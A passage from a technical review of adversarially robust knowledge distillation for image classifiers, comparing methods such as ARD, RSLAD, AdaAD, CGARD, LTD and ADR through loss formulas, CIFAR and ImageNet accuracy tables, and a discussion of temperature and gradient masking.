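The ResNet18 teacher also seems to have been a weak example of its kind. Distilling it into another ResNet18 raised robust accuracy from 44.46% to 51.21%, but doing the same with MobileNetV2 raised it only from 46.90% to 47.95%. Later tests of ResNet18 self-distillation under AutoAttack found smaller effects:

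| Study | Distillation method | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, adversarially trained teacher | ARD | 46.70% | 48.05% |
| Zhu and colleagues, TRADES teacher | ARD | 49.47% | 49.92% |
| Huang and colleagues, adversarially trained teacher | ARD | 47.69% | 46.61% |
| Zi and colleagues, TRADES teacher | RSLAD | 49.23% | 50.75% |

The first two rows come from *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022), and the third comes from *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues). RSLAD is a successor to ARD. Students can beat their teachers under AutoAttack too, but usually by one or two points at most, and in one case the student did worse. Zi and colleagues call the effect "robust underfitting". They suggest that the first round of adversarial training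 leaves some attainable robustness unused, and that a second round with the first network as teacher recovers part of it.

### What the attack costs

Training the MobileNetV2 student with ARD took Goldblum and colleagues 41 hours, eight times as long as clean-only distillation and about as long as adversarial training without a teacher. Each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the student, so every update takes eleven such passes instead of one. The teacher adds almost nothing to the training time because its outputs on clean images never change, so one can compute and store them beforehand.

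One way to save time is to take fewer attack steps. With the WideResNet teacher, four steps instead of ten gave 84.28% clean and 46.49% robust accuracy, almost the same trade-off as a 5% weight on hard labels, and should take about half the time. Goldblum and colleagues recommend fewer steps over hard labels because of the time saved.

The other is Fast-ARD, which processes each batch several times in a row and uses every backward pass to update both the parameters and the attack. With four repeats and a quarter of the usual epochs, it took 5.15 hours and produced 37.07% robust accuracy. That is 15 points more than clean-only distillation from the same teacher in the same time, but 13 points less than full ARD.

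### Soft labels in every term

ARD still uses hard labels to choose the attack and, when α is below 1, in the clean term. Zi and colleagues replaced both with the teacher's soft labels and called the result Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD):

```
Loss = α · KL( t(x), s(x') ) + (1 − α) · KL( t(x), s(x) )

x' = the image within the budget that maximises KL( t(x), s(x') )
```

The temperature is 1 throughout. The correct label y does not appear anywhere, so the method could in principle use unlabelled images.

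The RSLAD attack maximizes the KL divergence from the teacher, so it can expose a student that is far too confident in the right answer, which an attack on the hard label would miss. Suppose the teacher gives a clean photograph of a cat a 60% probability of "cat" and 40% of "dog", and an attacker can push the student's probability for "cat" anywhere between 30% and 95%. An attack on the hard label pushes it to 30%. The RSLAD attack pushes it to 95%, because the KL divergence is 0.56 there and only 0.19 at 30%.

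Zi and colleagues distilled a TRADES WideResNet-34-10 into two small students on CIFAR-10. These are accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255, where the teacher had 53.08%:

| Training method | ResNet18 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 45.83% | 46.32% |
| TRADES, no teacher | 49.23% | 47.17% |
| ARD | 49.19% | 48.34% |
| RSLAD | 51.49% | 50.17% |

On ResNet18, ARD was no more robust than TRADES without a teacher, although its clean accuracy was two points higher. RSLAD was 2.3 points more robust than ARD. Some of that gain came from training for 300 epochs instead of 200, since ARD reached 49.70% robust accuracy with 300 epochs. Changing only ARD's attack raised this to 50.35%, changing only its loss raised it to 49.94%, and changing both raised it to 51.49%, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined.

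Goldblum and colleagues had tried similar changes to ARD, one at a time, and neither helped. A KL-based attack lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness, and an extra soft-label term on clean images sharply reduced robustness. The two studies differ in temperature and training length, among other things, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement.

Zi and colleagues also tested whether any soft labels would work. They ran RSLAD on the ResNet18 with labels from three sources. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.49% with robust labels, 47.88% with uniformly smoothed hard labels, and 42.87% with labels from an ordinary teacher. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen to 43.92% with the smoothed labels but was still 51.32% with the robust ones. Softness alone therefore does not prevent robust overfitting. The labels need to reflect which images a robust network classifies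 with low confidence.

### When the teacher fails on the student's attacks

A teacher's training prepares it for attacks on itself, and the student's attacks are different. Zhu and colleagues measured the teacher's accuracy on the images that attacks on the student produced and found that it fell steadily during distillation, as the student became more robust and its adversarial examples became harder. They divided the images into three cases:

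- If the teacher classifies both the clean and the attacked image correctly, the student should rely on it.
- If the teacher is right only on the clean image, the student should rely on it in part.
- If the teacher is wrong on both, the student should rely on its own output for the clean image.

Their method, Introspective Adversarial Distillation (IAD), replaces these cases with a continuous weight. In the version based on ARD, the loss is

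```
Loss = KL( t(x), s(x') ) + (1 − w) · KL( s(x), s(x') )

w = ( the teacher's probability for the correct class on x' )^β
```

The attack is the same as in ARD. The second term is the KL term from TRADES, which keeps the student's output on the attacked image close to its output on the clean one. This term gets more weight when the teacher assigns less probability to the correct class on the attacked image. The term has no effect for the first 60 epochs on ResNet18, because an untrained student's output is not worth preserving.

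In practice the adjustment is mild. Zhu and colleagues set β = 0.1, which gives the second term a weight of 0.07 if the teacher assigns the correct class a probability of 50% on the attacked image, 0.21 at 10%, and 0.37 at 1%. The teacher term keeps its full weight in every case, so this version never discounts a bad teacher. When they also multiplied the teacher term by w, clean accuracy rose from 82.09% to 83.33%, but accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 52.14% to 51.77%.

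The gains are correspondingly small. With a ResNet18 as both teacher and student, IAD raised accuracy under AutoAttack from ARD's 48.05% to 48.66% when the teacher came from adversarial training, and from 49.92% to 50.17% when it came from TRADES. It also made each epoch 17% slower and used 22% more memory. When Zi and colleagues ran IAD with their WideResNet teacher, a ResNet18 student got 49.10%, slightly below the 49.19% it got with ARD.

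A larger weight on the student's own output seems to help much more, but mainly under PGD. With a constant weight of 4, accuracy rose by 3.6 points to 55.78% under PGD-20 but by only half a point under the C&W attack, so testing only with PGD would have overestimated the benefit. Clean accuracy fell to 77.34%.

### An attack that looks for disagreement

ARD, RSLAD and IAD all train the student towards a target that stays fixed for every attacked version of an image. But a robust teacher's own output changes somewhat within the budget, and Huang and colleagues argue that forcing the student to be constant there makes it too smooth and costs clean accuracy. In their method, Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (AdaAD), both networks receive the attacked image:

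```
Loss = α · KL( t(x'), s(x') ) + (1 − α) · KL( t(x), s(x) )

x' = the image within the budget that maximises KL( t(x'), s(x') )
```

They set α = 1, so only the first term remained. The attack searches for the point where teacher and student disagree most, even if the student is correct there. The student then learns to agree with the teacher at that point.

Huang and colleagues distilled a WideResNet-34-20, which had 57.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, into a ResNet18. AdaAD gave the student 85.58% clean accuracy and 51.37% under AutoAttack. RSLAD gave 83.52% and 48.66%, and ARD gave 84.03% and 48.07%. Both older methods were again less robust than TRADES without a teacher, which reached 49.21%. Adding IAD's self-reliance term to AdaAD raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 52.96%.

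AdaAD also works with a much larger search region during training. When Huang and colleagues raised the training budget from 8/255 to 32/255, clean accuracy fell below 60% for every other method they tried, because no small network can keep its output constant over such a large region. AdaAD's clean accuracy barely changed, and its robustness at the usual test budget of 8/255 rose. The ResNet18 student's accuracy under AutoAttack increased from 50.06% to 52.86%, above the 51.79% of its WideResNet-34-10 teacher. The explanation for an ARD student outperforming its teacher does not apply here, because a student that matched the teacher at every point would have exactly the teacher's robust accuracy. The student must have gained from matching the teacher imperfectly, perhaps because a smaller network smooths over some of the teacher's mistakes.

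The extra computation comes from the teacher. The attack needs gradients through both networks at every step, and stored soft labels can't be used because the teacher's input keeps changing. Goldblum and colleagues count about 13.3 billion multiply-add operations for one forward pass through a WideResNet-34-10 and 1.1 billion for a ResNet18. An attack step through both therefore needs about 13 times as much arithmetic as one through the ResNet18 alone. With a MobileNetV2 student, the factor is about 70.

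*MMARD* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of attack and the same main loss. It adds a term that treats the correct label and the outputs on the clean and attacked images as the corners of a triangle. The angle at the correct label describes how an attack moves the output relative to that label, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's angle.

Wang and colleagues used the same teacher as Zi and colleagues, so the results are comparable. Under AutoAttack, MMARD reached 52.50% accuracy on ResNet18 and 51.15% on MobileNetV2, about one point above RSLAD on each. The triangle term supplied less than half of the gain on ResNet18, where accuracy was 52.05% without it. Wang and colleagues also added their attack to ARD and IAD, but they trained these versions for 300 epochs and reported the original methods' results after 200. The attack seemed to raise ARD on ResNet18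 from 49.19% to 49.78%. But Zi and colleagues got 49.70% from unmodified ARD with 300 epochs, so the new attack probably improved clean accuracy and did little for robustness.

Results conflict on whether the teacher should process the attacked image. When Zi and colleagues used t(x') in both the attack and the attacked term of the loss, their ResNet18 fell to 79.04% clean accuracy and 49.83% under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues, with the same teacher and student and nearly the same loss, got 84.06% and 52.05% without the triangle term. One possible reason is that an attack can either follow gradients through the teacher or treat the teacher's latest output as fixed, and only the first method actually searches for the greatest disagreement.

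### Matching slopes as well as outputs

The clean-only method KDIGA matched the teacher's gradients directly, which requires differentiating a gradient. Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, found a way around this for students under attack. Robust networks are close to linear within the budget. With random noise of 8/255, a straight-line approximation missed less than 2% of the output of three robust teachers. For such a network f, the difference f(x + δ) − f(x − δ) is about twice the gradient multiplied by δ. So it is enough to match differences between outputs:

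```
Extra loss = D( s(x + δ) − s(x − δ),  t(x + δ) − t(x − δ) )
```

D is any measure of distance, s and t here are the networks' outputs, and δ is the perturbation the training attack has already found. The term can be added to any of the methods above. With one WideResNet teacher and a ResNet18 student on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.49% to 50.20% for ARD and from 52.13% to 53.10% for RSLAD. Adding it to the combination of AdaAD and IAD gave the best result, raising accuracy from 52.88% to 54.02%.

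Lee and colleagues report larger gains on CIFAR-100, of up to four points for ARD. Those figures need some caution because in 22 of the 30 CIFAR-100 rows, accuracy is exactly 4.00 points higher under FGSM than under PGD, which would be very unlikely if the two were measured separately. The CIFAR-10 results do not have this pattern.

### Examples that are easy for the teacher

The most recent method, Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation (CGARD), searches for two altered versions of each image. As Li and colleagues describe it, one version, x', is an attack on the student. The other, x'', goes to the teacher, whose loss against the correct label must be no higher than on the clean image. The search moves both versions to make the student's output on x' and the teacher's output on x'' as different as possible:

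```
maximise  ½ · [ KL( s(x') ‖ t(x'') ) + KL( t(x'') ‖ s(x') ) ]
such that  CE( y, t(x'') ) ≤ CE( y, t(x) )
```

Both versions start from the clean image plus a little noise and take ten steps of 2/255. Whenever a step makes x'' harder for the teacher than the clean image was, the algorithm resets x'' to the clean image. The student then learns from two targets for the same attacked image, with α = 0.7:

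```
Loss = (1 − α) · KL( t(x'') ‖ s(x') ) + α · KL( t(x') ‖ s(x') )
```

Li and colleagues use a bound to motivate the easy examples. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability p, that class's logit leads every other by at least log(p / (1 − p)). Raising p from 60% to 90% raises this minimum lead from 0.4 to 2.2. If no logit can change by more than L per unit of perturbation, an attacker has to move the image by at least the lead divided by 2L to change the teacher's answer. The target therefore comes from a point where the teacher is harder to fool. But the bound applies only to the teacher, so experiments must test whether this helps the student.

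The ablations suggest that combining the two halves of the loss helps slightly. With a ResNet18 student on CIFAR-10, either half alone gave about 51.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, and both together gave 52.46%. Searching for x' and x'' jointly mattered more. When Li and colleagues fixed x'' first and then searched for x', they got 51.01%, though clean accuracy was 1.3 points higher.

### The methods side by side

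In the table below, x' is the attacked image and x'' is CGARD's easy version of it. The table leaves out temperatures.

| Method | The training attack maximises | Target for the attacked image | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | CE(y, s(x')) | Correct label | CE(y, s(x')) |
| ARD | CE(y, s(x')) | Teacher's output on the clean image | α·KL(t(x), s(x')) + (1 − α)·CE(y, s(x)) |
| RSLAD | KL(t(x), s(x')) | Teacher's output on the clean image | α·KL(t(x), s(x')) + (1 − α)·KL(t(x), s(x)) |
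| IAD | CE(y, s(x')) | Teacher's and student's outputs on the clean image | KL(t(x), s(x')) + (1 − w)·KL(s(x), s(x')) |
| AdaAD | KL(t(x'), s(x')) | Teacher's output on the attacked image | α·KL(t(x'), s(x')) + (1 − α)·KL(t(x), s(x)) |
| MMARD | KL(t(x'), s(x')) | Teacher's output on the attacked image | KL(t(x'), s(x')) + triangle term |
| CGARD | Two-way KL between t(x'') and s(x') | Teacher's outputs on the easy and the attacked image | (1 − α)·KL(t(x''), s(x')) + α·KL(t(x'), s(x')) |

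Li and colleagues reran most of these methods on CIFAR-10 with one teacher, a WideResNet-34-10 with 84.75% clean accuracy and 54.33% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The teacher was trained with squeeze training, a form of adversarial training that also uses easy examples. For comparison, they also used squeeze training to train the two students without a teacher.

| Training method | ResNet18, clean | ResNet18, AutoAttack | MobileNetV2, clean | MobileNetV2, AutoAttack |
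|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 82.50% | 48.04% | 79.99% | 45.11% |
| TRADES, no teacher | 82.78% | 47.63% | 80.98% | 46.51% |
| Squeeze training, no teacher | 83.43% | 50.01% | 80.05% | 47.12% |
| ARD | 83.29% | 50.01% | 81.80% | 48.67% |
| IAD | 82.84% | 50.10% | 81.44% | 48.06% |
| RSLAD | 82.98% | 51.49% | 83.11% | 50.28% |
| AdaAD | 84.28% | 52.02% | 83.86% | 49.95% |
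| CGARD | 82.96% | 52.46% | 82.19% | 50.86% |

No student outperformed this teacher. CGARD produced the most robust student on both networks, beating the best training without a teacher by 2.5 points on ResNet18 and 3.7 points on the smaller MobileNetV2. ARD only matched squeeze training on ResNet18, so much of the benefit of distillation depends on the later changes to the attack and the targets. AdaAD produced the student with the highest clean accuracy on both networks.

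CGARD beats the next best method by 0.44 points on ResNet18, or 44 of the 10,000 test images. Li and colleagues do not report how much results vary between repeated runs. Results from different laboratories differ by more than 0.44 points. Five of the studies in this section trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and no teacher, and their accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255 range from 47.09% to 49.47%.

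## Choosing the temperature

The methods in the last section use different temperatures. ARD runs teacher and student at T = 30 and does about as well at 1 or 50. RSLAD keeps T at 1, because Zi and colleagues found that raising it was unnecessary once every label came from a robust teacher. Part of the confusion is that "temperature" refers to two operations. Raising the temperature of the teacher's labels softens the target and so changes what the student learns. Training the student at one temperature and running it at another can change the scale of its logits, but this doesn't move the decision boundaries and can only hide gradients.

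### Softening and rescaling

Suppose the teacher has logits v and gives its soft labels at temperature T_t, while the student trains at temperature T_s. A student that matches the labels exactly has logits

```
z = v · T_s / T_t
```

apart from a constant added to all of them, which the softmax ignores. Take the cat photograph again, for which an ordinary teacher produces logits of 8, 4 and 1 for cat, dog and truck.

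- **Both temperatures at 30, as in ARD.** The temperatures cancel, so the student also learns 8, 4 and 1. When it runs at T = 1, it gives "cat" 98%.
- **Labels at T = 5, student at T = 1.** The student learns 1.6, 0.8 and 0.2 and gives "cat" 59%, in training and in use alike.
- **Defensive distillation at T = 5.** Here the teacher's own logits have grown to something like 40, 20 and 5, and the student inherits them. At T = 1, it gives dog and truck together about two chances in a billion.

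Fitting hard labels at a high temperature and then removing the temperature masks gradients. At T = 100, this led to the underflow described earlier. Changing the temperature between training and use is not enough to cause masking, since ARD also does this without masking gradients.

Distillation is not even necessary for this. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, trained single networks on hard labels at various temperatures, with no teacher, and then ran and attacked them at T = 1. These are their results for a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

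| Training temperature | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

Xuan and colleagues present the results in the PGD column as a surprising benefit of high temperatures. They argue that training at a high temperature places each image at nearly the same distance from all the wrong classes, so an untargeted attack has no clear direction to follow. They concede that the networks do not resist targeted attacks.

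Gradient masking is a simpler explanation. At T = 100, PGD lowers accuracy by less than one point, and their plots show almost the same logits before and after the attack. They argue that attacking at T = 1 leaves the gradients intact, but at T = 1 inflated logits push the softmax outputs close to 0 or 1. They did not attack the logits divided by 100. Even the C&W accuracies are probably too high, because their undefended network kept 19% accuracy, whereas Zi and colleagues measured 0% for an undefended ResNet18 under a C&W attack with the same budget.

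Raising the training temperature from T = 1 to T = 30 increased clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 74.58% to 78.27%. At a low temperature, the gradient mostly pushes an image away from its most likely wrong class, whereas a high temperature makes it push the image away from all the wrong classes about equally.

Xuan and colleagues also tried a temperature in mixed adversarial training, dividing the logits by T in the clean term only:

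```
Loss = CE(y, softmax(z(x) / T)) + CE(y, softmax(z(x')))
```

Accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 42.63% at T = 1 to 49.16% at T = 70, while clean accuracy fell from 85.67% to 84.28%. The robustness gain may come from a weaker clean term rather than from the temperature itself. Dividing by T limits the clean term's gradient on any logit to 1/T, so at T = 70 the training is close to using PGD examples alone, which other studies found slightly more robust than an equal mixture. PGD-20 was the only attack in this test.

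### Low Temperature Distillation

In *LTD*, Chen and Lee (2021) proposed softening the target while leaving the student's temperature unchanged. They argue that hard labels, also called one-hot labels, misdescribe some images. Some handwritten digits in MNIST could be either of two numbers, and many ImageNet photographs show several objects. ImageNet even has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". A network that fits one-hot labels for such images becomes overconfident about them.

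Chen and Lee measure a network's error by the KL divergence from an image's true label distribution y* to the network's output. Nobody knows y*, but one can ask when a softer label would be closer to it. With two classes, raising the temperature from t₁ to t₂ helps if

```
y*_1 / y*_2  ≤  | log( p_2(t₂) / p_2(t₁) )  /  log( p_1(t₂) / p_1(t₁) ) |
```

where class 1 is the likelier one. Suppose a teacher gives class 1 a probability of 99.9% at T = 1. Softening this to 99% is an improvement if the true probability of class 2 is above 0.4%. At T = 5 the label is already down to 80%, and going on to T = 7 helps only if the true probability of class 2 is above about 23%. Few images are that ambiguous, which is the case for keeping the temperature low. The calculation concerns labels for clean images, though, so whether better labels make a network harder to attack is a matter for experiment.

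The loss is TRADES with a soft label in place of the hard one:

```
Loss = L( t_T(x), s(x) ) + λ · KL( s(x), s(x') )
```

The first loss term fits the student's output on the clean image to the label the teacher produces at temperature T, and λ is about 6. The student's softmax stays at temperature 1 in both terms and at inference, so its logits keep their scale. Chen and Lee still gave this as the safeguard against gradient masking in their November 2025 revision.

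The teacher in LTD is not robust. It has the same architecture as the student and ordinary training, with at least 94.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The student's resistance to attack comes from its own adversarial training, and the teacher only improves the labels. Chen and Lee did try an adversarially trained teacher, but the student's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 82%, which they considered unacceptable. They give no robust accuracy for that student, so it is hard to say what they gave up. (Later researchers have used finished LTD networks as robust teachers.)

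This seems to contradict Zi and colleagues, whose RSLAD student lost almost nine points under AutoAttack when its labels came from an ordinary teacher. The results probably differ because RSLAD uses the labels both to choose the attack and as the target for attacked images, so the student has to reproduce an ordinary network's confidence under attack. In LTD, the labels affect only the clean term.

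### What the headline figures contain

Chen and Lee report robust accuracies of 58.19% on CIFAR-10, 31.13% on CIFAR-100 and 42.08% on ImageNet, all under AutoAttack and without extra training data. The CIFAR figures also depend on adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Base method | Without LTD | With LTD |
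|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 53.08% | 55.09% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-34-10 | AWP | 56.17% | 56.90% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-34-20 | AWP | Not reported | 58.19% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-34-10 | AWP | 28.86% | 31.13% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | Adversarial training | 38.14% | 42.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet50 | Adversarial training | 34.96% | 36.82% |

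On CIFAR-10, LTD adds two points to TRADES but only 0.7 to AWP, and much of the 58.19% comes from AWP and the larger network. The gain on CIFAR-100 is larger, and clean accuracy also rose there, from 60.38% to 64.32%. The ImageNet gain on the wider network is the largest in the table, which fits the argument about ambiguous photographs. But the baselines there are another group's published networks, so other differences in training may explain part of the gain. The ImageNet budget is also half the CIFAR one, and the test covers 5,000 images.

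### How much the temperature matters

Chen and Lee varied the teacher's temperature on CIFAR-10, with TRADES as the base method and a WideResNet-34-10 as the student.

| Labels | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (TRADES) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| T = 1 | 84.51% | 54.38% |
| T = 2 | 84.96% | 54.90% |
| T = 3 | 85.48% | 55.03% |
| T = 5 | 86.20% | 55.09% |
| T = 8 | 85.23% | 54.63% |
| T = 10 | 84.72% | 53.56% |
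| T = 12 | 77.45% | 43.85% |
| T = 15 | 94.72% | 0.00% |
| T = 20 | 94.39% | 0.00% |
| T = 50 | 86.63% | Not reported |

Robust accuracy varies by 0.7 points between T = 1 and T = 8. Using the teacher's labels at T = 1 already gives 1.3 of the two points gained over TRADES, so most of the gain comes from using the labels, not from softening them further. Raising the temperature helps clean accuracy more, adding 1.7 points between T = 1 and T = 5. The method fails above T = 10.

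The cat photograph shows how a target can become too flat for a student to learn from. The last column below is the KL loss of a student that assigns each of the three classes a probability of one third, whatever the image.

| T | Cat | Dog | Truck | Loss from ignoring the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 59.0% | 26.5% | 14.5% | 0.15 |
| 15 | 41.8% | 32.0% | 26.2% | 0.018 |
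| 50 | 35.8% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 0.002 |

At T = 1, the student can greatly reduce its loss by recognising the cat. At T = 50, its loss is within 0.002 of the minimum even if it ignores the picture, and the gradient on its cat logit has shrunk from −0.65 to −0.02. In standard distillation, the student's softmax also uses the high temperature, and a factor of T² restores the gradient, so ARD could still work at T = 50. LTD keeps the student at T = 1 and has no such factor.

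The students at T = 15 and T = 20 failed differently. They had over 94% clean accuracy but no robustness, like a network with ordinary training. Their robust accuracy during training was almost 100%, which means that the training attack had stopped working. Chen and Lee call this gradient masking and compare it to defensive distillation. The comparison is doubtful, because matching a flat label makes a student's logits smaller, whereas defensive distillation makes them larger. One possible cause is that very small gradients in the training attack were rounded to zero, since Chen and Lee trained in mixed precision, which uses 16-bit numbers for some of the arithmetic. They did not test this.

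AutoAttack revealed the failure, and it is also their main evidence that the low-temperature students are sound. The evidence is good, but it would be stronger if they had also reported accuracy at larger perturbation budgets or a separate result for AutoAttack's gradient-free attack.

Their method for choosing the temperature is less convincing. They first train networks on clean images with labels at various temperatures and rule out any temperature that makes clean accuracy too low. This excluded T = 50 but left T = 15 and T = 20, where robust accuracy was zero. They then pick the remaining temperature with the lowest training loss, but losses at different temperatures are not comparable. If the first term is a KL divergence, flat targets give a low loss even to a student that has learned nothing, as in the last table. If it is a cross-entropy, the loss cannot fall below the entropy of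 the labels, so the comparison favours hard targets. Comparing robust accuracy on held-out images would be slower, but it would directly measure what the temperature is meant to improve.

### A network that softens its own labels

Wu, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, did away with the separate teacher. In their method, ADR, the teacher is a running average of the student's own weights. After each update, the average keeps 99.5% of its old value and takes 0.5% from the student. For a clean image x with hard label y, the training target is

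```
P      = softmax( average network's logits / τ )
λ_x    = λ − ( highest probability in P − probability of the correct class )
target = λ_x · P + (1 − λ_x) · y
```

with λ_x kept between 0 and 1. The target replaces the hard label both in the attack and in the loss on the attacked image.

The correction to λ ensures that the true class has the highest probability in the target. Suppose λ = 0.9 and the average network classifies an image of a cat as 30% cat, 50% dog and 20% truck. The uncorrected target would be 37% cat and 45% dog, so the correction lowers λ_x to 0.7, which changes the target to 51% cat, 35% dog and 14% truck.

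Both settings change during training. Early on, the average network knows little, so a higher τ flattens its output and a lower λ gives the hard label more weight. On CIFAR-10, τ falls from 2.5 to 2 while λ rises from 0.7 to 0.95. These are the accuracies of a ResNet18 under AutoAttack at 8/255, at its best point in training and at the end:

| Dataset | Adversarial training, best | Adversarial training, end | With ADR, best | With ADR, end |
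|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.81% | 43.19% | 50.38% | 47.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.95% | 19.66% | 26.87% | 24.23% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 18.06% | 15.86% | 19.46% | 18.83% |

ADR adds between 1.4 and 1.9 points at the best checkpoint and more at the final one, because it reduces robust overfitting. It requires one extra forward pass per update, which lengthened a ResNet18 epoch on CIFAR-10 from 81 to 83 seconds.

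Changing the temperature during training contributes little of this gain. With λ on its usual schedule, a constant τ of 2 gave 50.2% on CIFAR-10 and the falling τ gave 50.4%. A constant τ of 1 gave 49.0%, hardly better than hard labels. Replacing the average network's output with a uniform distribution, which corresponds to an infinite temperature, still gave 49.8%. Most of the gain therefore comes from using a soft target at all, and information about which classes resemble each other adds about half a point.

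The targets end up much flatter than a single softening at τ = 2 would make them, because the softening compounds. A student that matches labels made at τ = 2 has logits about half as large as the average network's. The average then moves towards the student, which makes the next labels flatter still. Only the hard label's share of the target stops this flattening. With ten classes, λ = 0.95, τ = 2 and nine equally likely wrong classes, the process settles with the correct class at 17.7% and each of the others at 9.1%. That output has an entropy of 2.28, compared with 2.30 for a uniform output. Wu and colleagues' plots show finished networks with similar entropies, from about 2.18 to 2.30.

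An LTD label at T = 15 is about as flat as the outputs of ADR's networks. If the correct class's logit is 10 higher than each of the other nine, its probability in the label is 18%. Since ADR's networks are robust, flat targets alone cannot explain why LTD's students lost all their robustness.

Wu and colleagues checked for masking by raising the PGD budget until accuracy reached 0% and by running up to 1,024 attack steps. Steps beyond the first 16 made little difference. Over five runs on CIFAR-10, ADR raised average accuracy under PGD-100 from 52.60% to 54.91%. The standard deviations were below 0.2 points, so chance does not explain the improvement. The gain was smaller under AutoAttack, so PGD did exaggerate the benefit somewhat.

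The ADR paper also claims an advantage over distillation from a separate robust teacher, reporting 28.50% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 against 26.70% for RSLAD. But the 28.50% result relies on AWP and on testing the averaged weights instead of the student's. ADR alone reached 26.87%, practically the same as RSLAD. That is still a good result for a method that needs no separate teacher.

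### The temperatures compared

| Method | Teacher's training | Soft labels | Student's training | Student's use | Student's logits in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | T, up to 100 | Same T | Same T | 1 | About T times larger than normal |
| ARD | 1 | 30 on CIFAR-10 | 30 | 1 | Normal |
| RSLAD | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Normal |
| LTD | 1 | 5 on CIFAR-10 | 1 | 1 | About 5 times smaller than its teacher's |
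| ADR | No separate teacher | 2.5 to 2 on CIFAR-10, 1.5 to 1 on CIFAR-100, 2 to 1.5 on TinyImageNet | 1 | 1 | Much smaller than normal |

The ARD row assumes a loss with no hard-label term, as in most of Goldblum and colleagues' experiments. When the term is included, ARD computes it at the high temperature too, so a large weight on it would push the logits up.

No single temperature suits every dataset. *ADS-C* (2026), a study of how to stop outsiders from copying a classifier by distillation, also tests ordinary distillation without that protection. Softening the labels to T = 4 raised the student's accuracy by 4.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.6 on TinyImageNet but lowered it by 1.0 on CIFAR-10. At T = 12, the loss on CIFAR-10 was 6.5 points. Class count and label softness do not explain the difference between datasets. CIFAR-10 labels at T = 10 had the same median confidence (42%) as CIFAR-100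 labels at T = 4, yet the CIFAR-10 student lost 5.2 points. *ADS-C* attributes the difference to how much useful information the teacher has about the wrong classes.

Robust training follows a different pattern. LTD worked best on CIFAR-10 at T = 5, a temperature at which ordinary distillation already loses accuracy. ADR uses lower temperatures on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, probably because a robust network is already so unsure among 100 classes that its labels need little further softening.

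A single temperature may also not suit every image. Lee and Chung trace robust overfitting to confident labels on images that the student cannot learn robustly, but a temperature high enough to soften those labels may soften others too much. Suppose that, with two classes, a teacher favours the correct class by 10 logits on one image and by 2 on another, and only the first label is too confident. Lowering the correct class's probability to 70% in the first label takes a temperature of about 12, which lowers it to 54% in the second. Chen and Lee suggest adjusting the temperature to the teacher's confidence on each image, and some methods with two teachers set each teacher's temperature based on the entropy of its outputs.

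## Separate teachers for clean and adversarial images

A student trained to match a robust teacher also learns its mistakes on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, Zi and colleagues used RSLAD to distill a TRADES WideResNet with 84.9% clean accuracy into a ResNet18, which reached 83.99%. A ResNet18 reaches 94.57% with ordinary training. Better attacks and softer labels have recovered a percentage point or two of this loss. A more direct remedy is to add a second teacher with ordinary training and have each teacher label the images it classifies well.

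### MTARD

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced Accuracy and Robustness via Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*, called their version MTARD. PGD attacks the student for ten steps, as in ARD. The student then learns from the clean teacher's output on the clean image and the robust teacher's output on the attacked one:

```
Loss = w_c · KL( t_c(x), s(x) ) + w_r · KL( t_r(x'), s(x') )
```

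Here t_c is the clean teacher, t_r is the robust teacher, and x' is the attacked image. The loss is the 2014 mixed loss, except that each half uses soft labels from a different teacher. For CIFAR-10, the clean teacher was a ResNet56 with 93.18% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under PGD, and the robust teacher was the TRADES WideResNet.

Equal fixed weights worked poorly. One likely reason is that the two losses start on different scales. An untrained student gives each of ten classes about 10%. Its KL divergence is 2.30 from a clean teacher that is certain, but only 0.75 from a robust teacher that gives the correct class 60% and splits the rest evenly. MTARD therefore divides each loss by its value at the first training step, which leaves the fraction still to be learned, and gives more weight to the teacher whose fraction is larger:

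```
r_r = ( L_r / L_r(0) ) / ( L_c / L_c(0) + L_r / L_r(0) )
w_r ← 0.025 · r_r + 0.975 · w_r          w_c = 1 − w_r
```

Suppose the clean loss has fallen to 20% of its starting value and the robust loss to 60%. Then r_r is 0.75, and the robust teacher's weight moves from 0.5 towards 0.75. It covers half that distance in about 27 updates, a small part of an epoch. The rule equalises progress on the two losses, but equal progress may not produce the balance of accuracies that a user wants.

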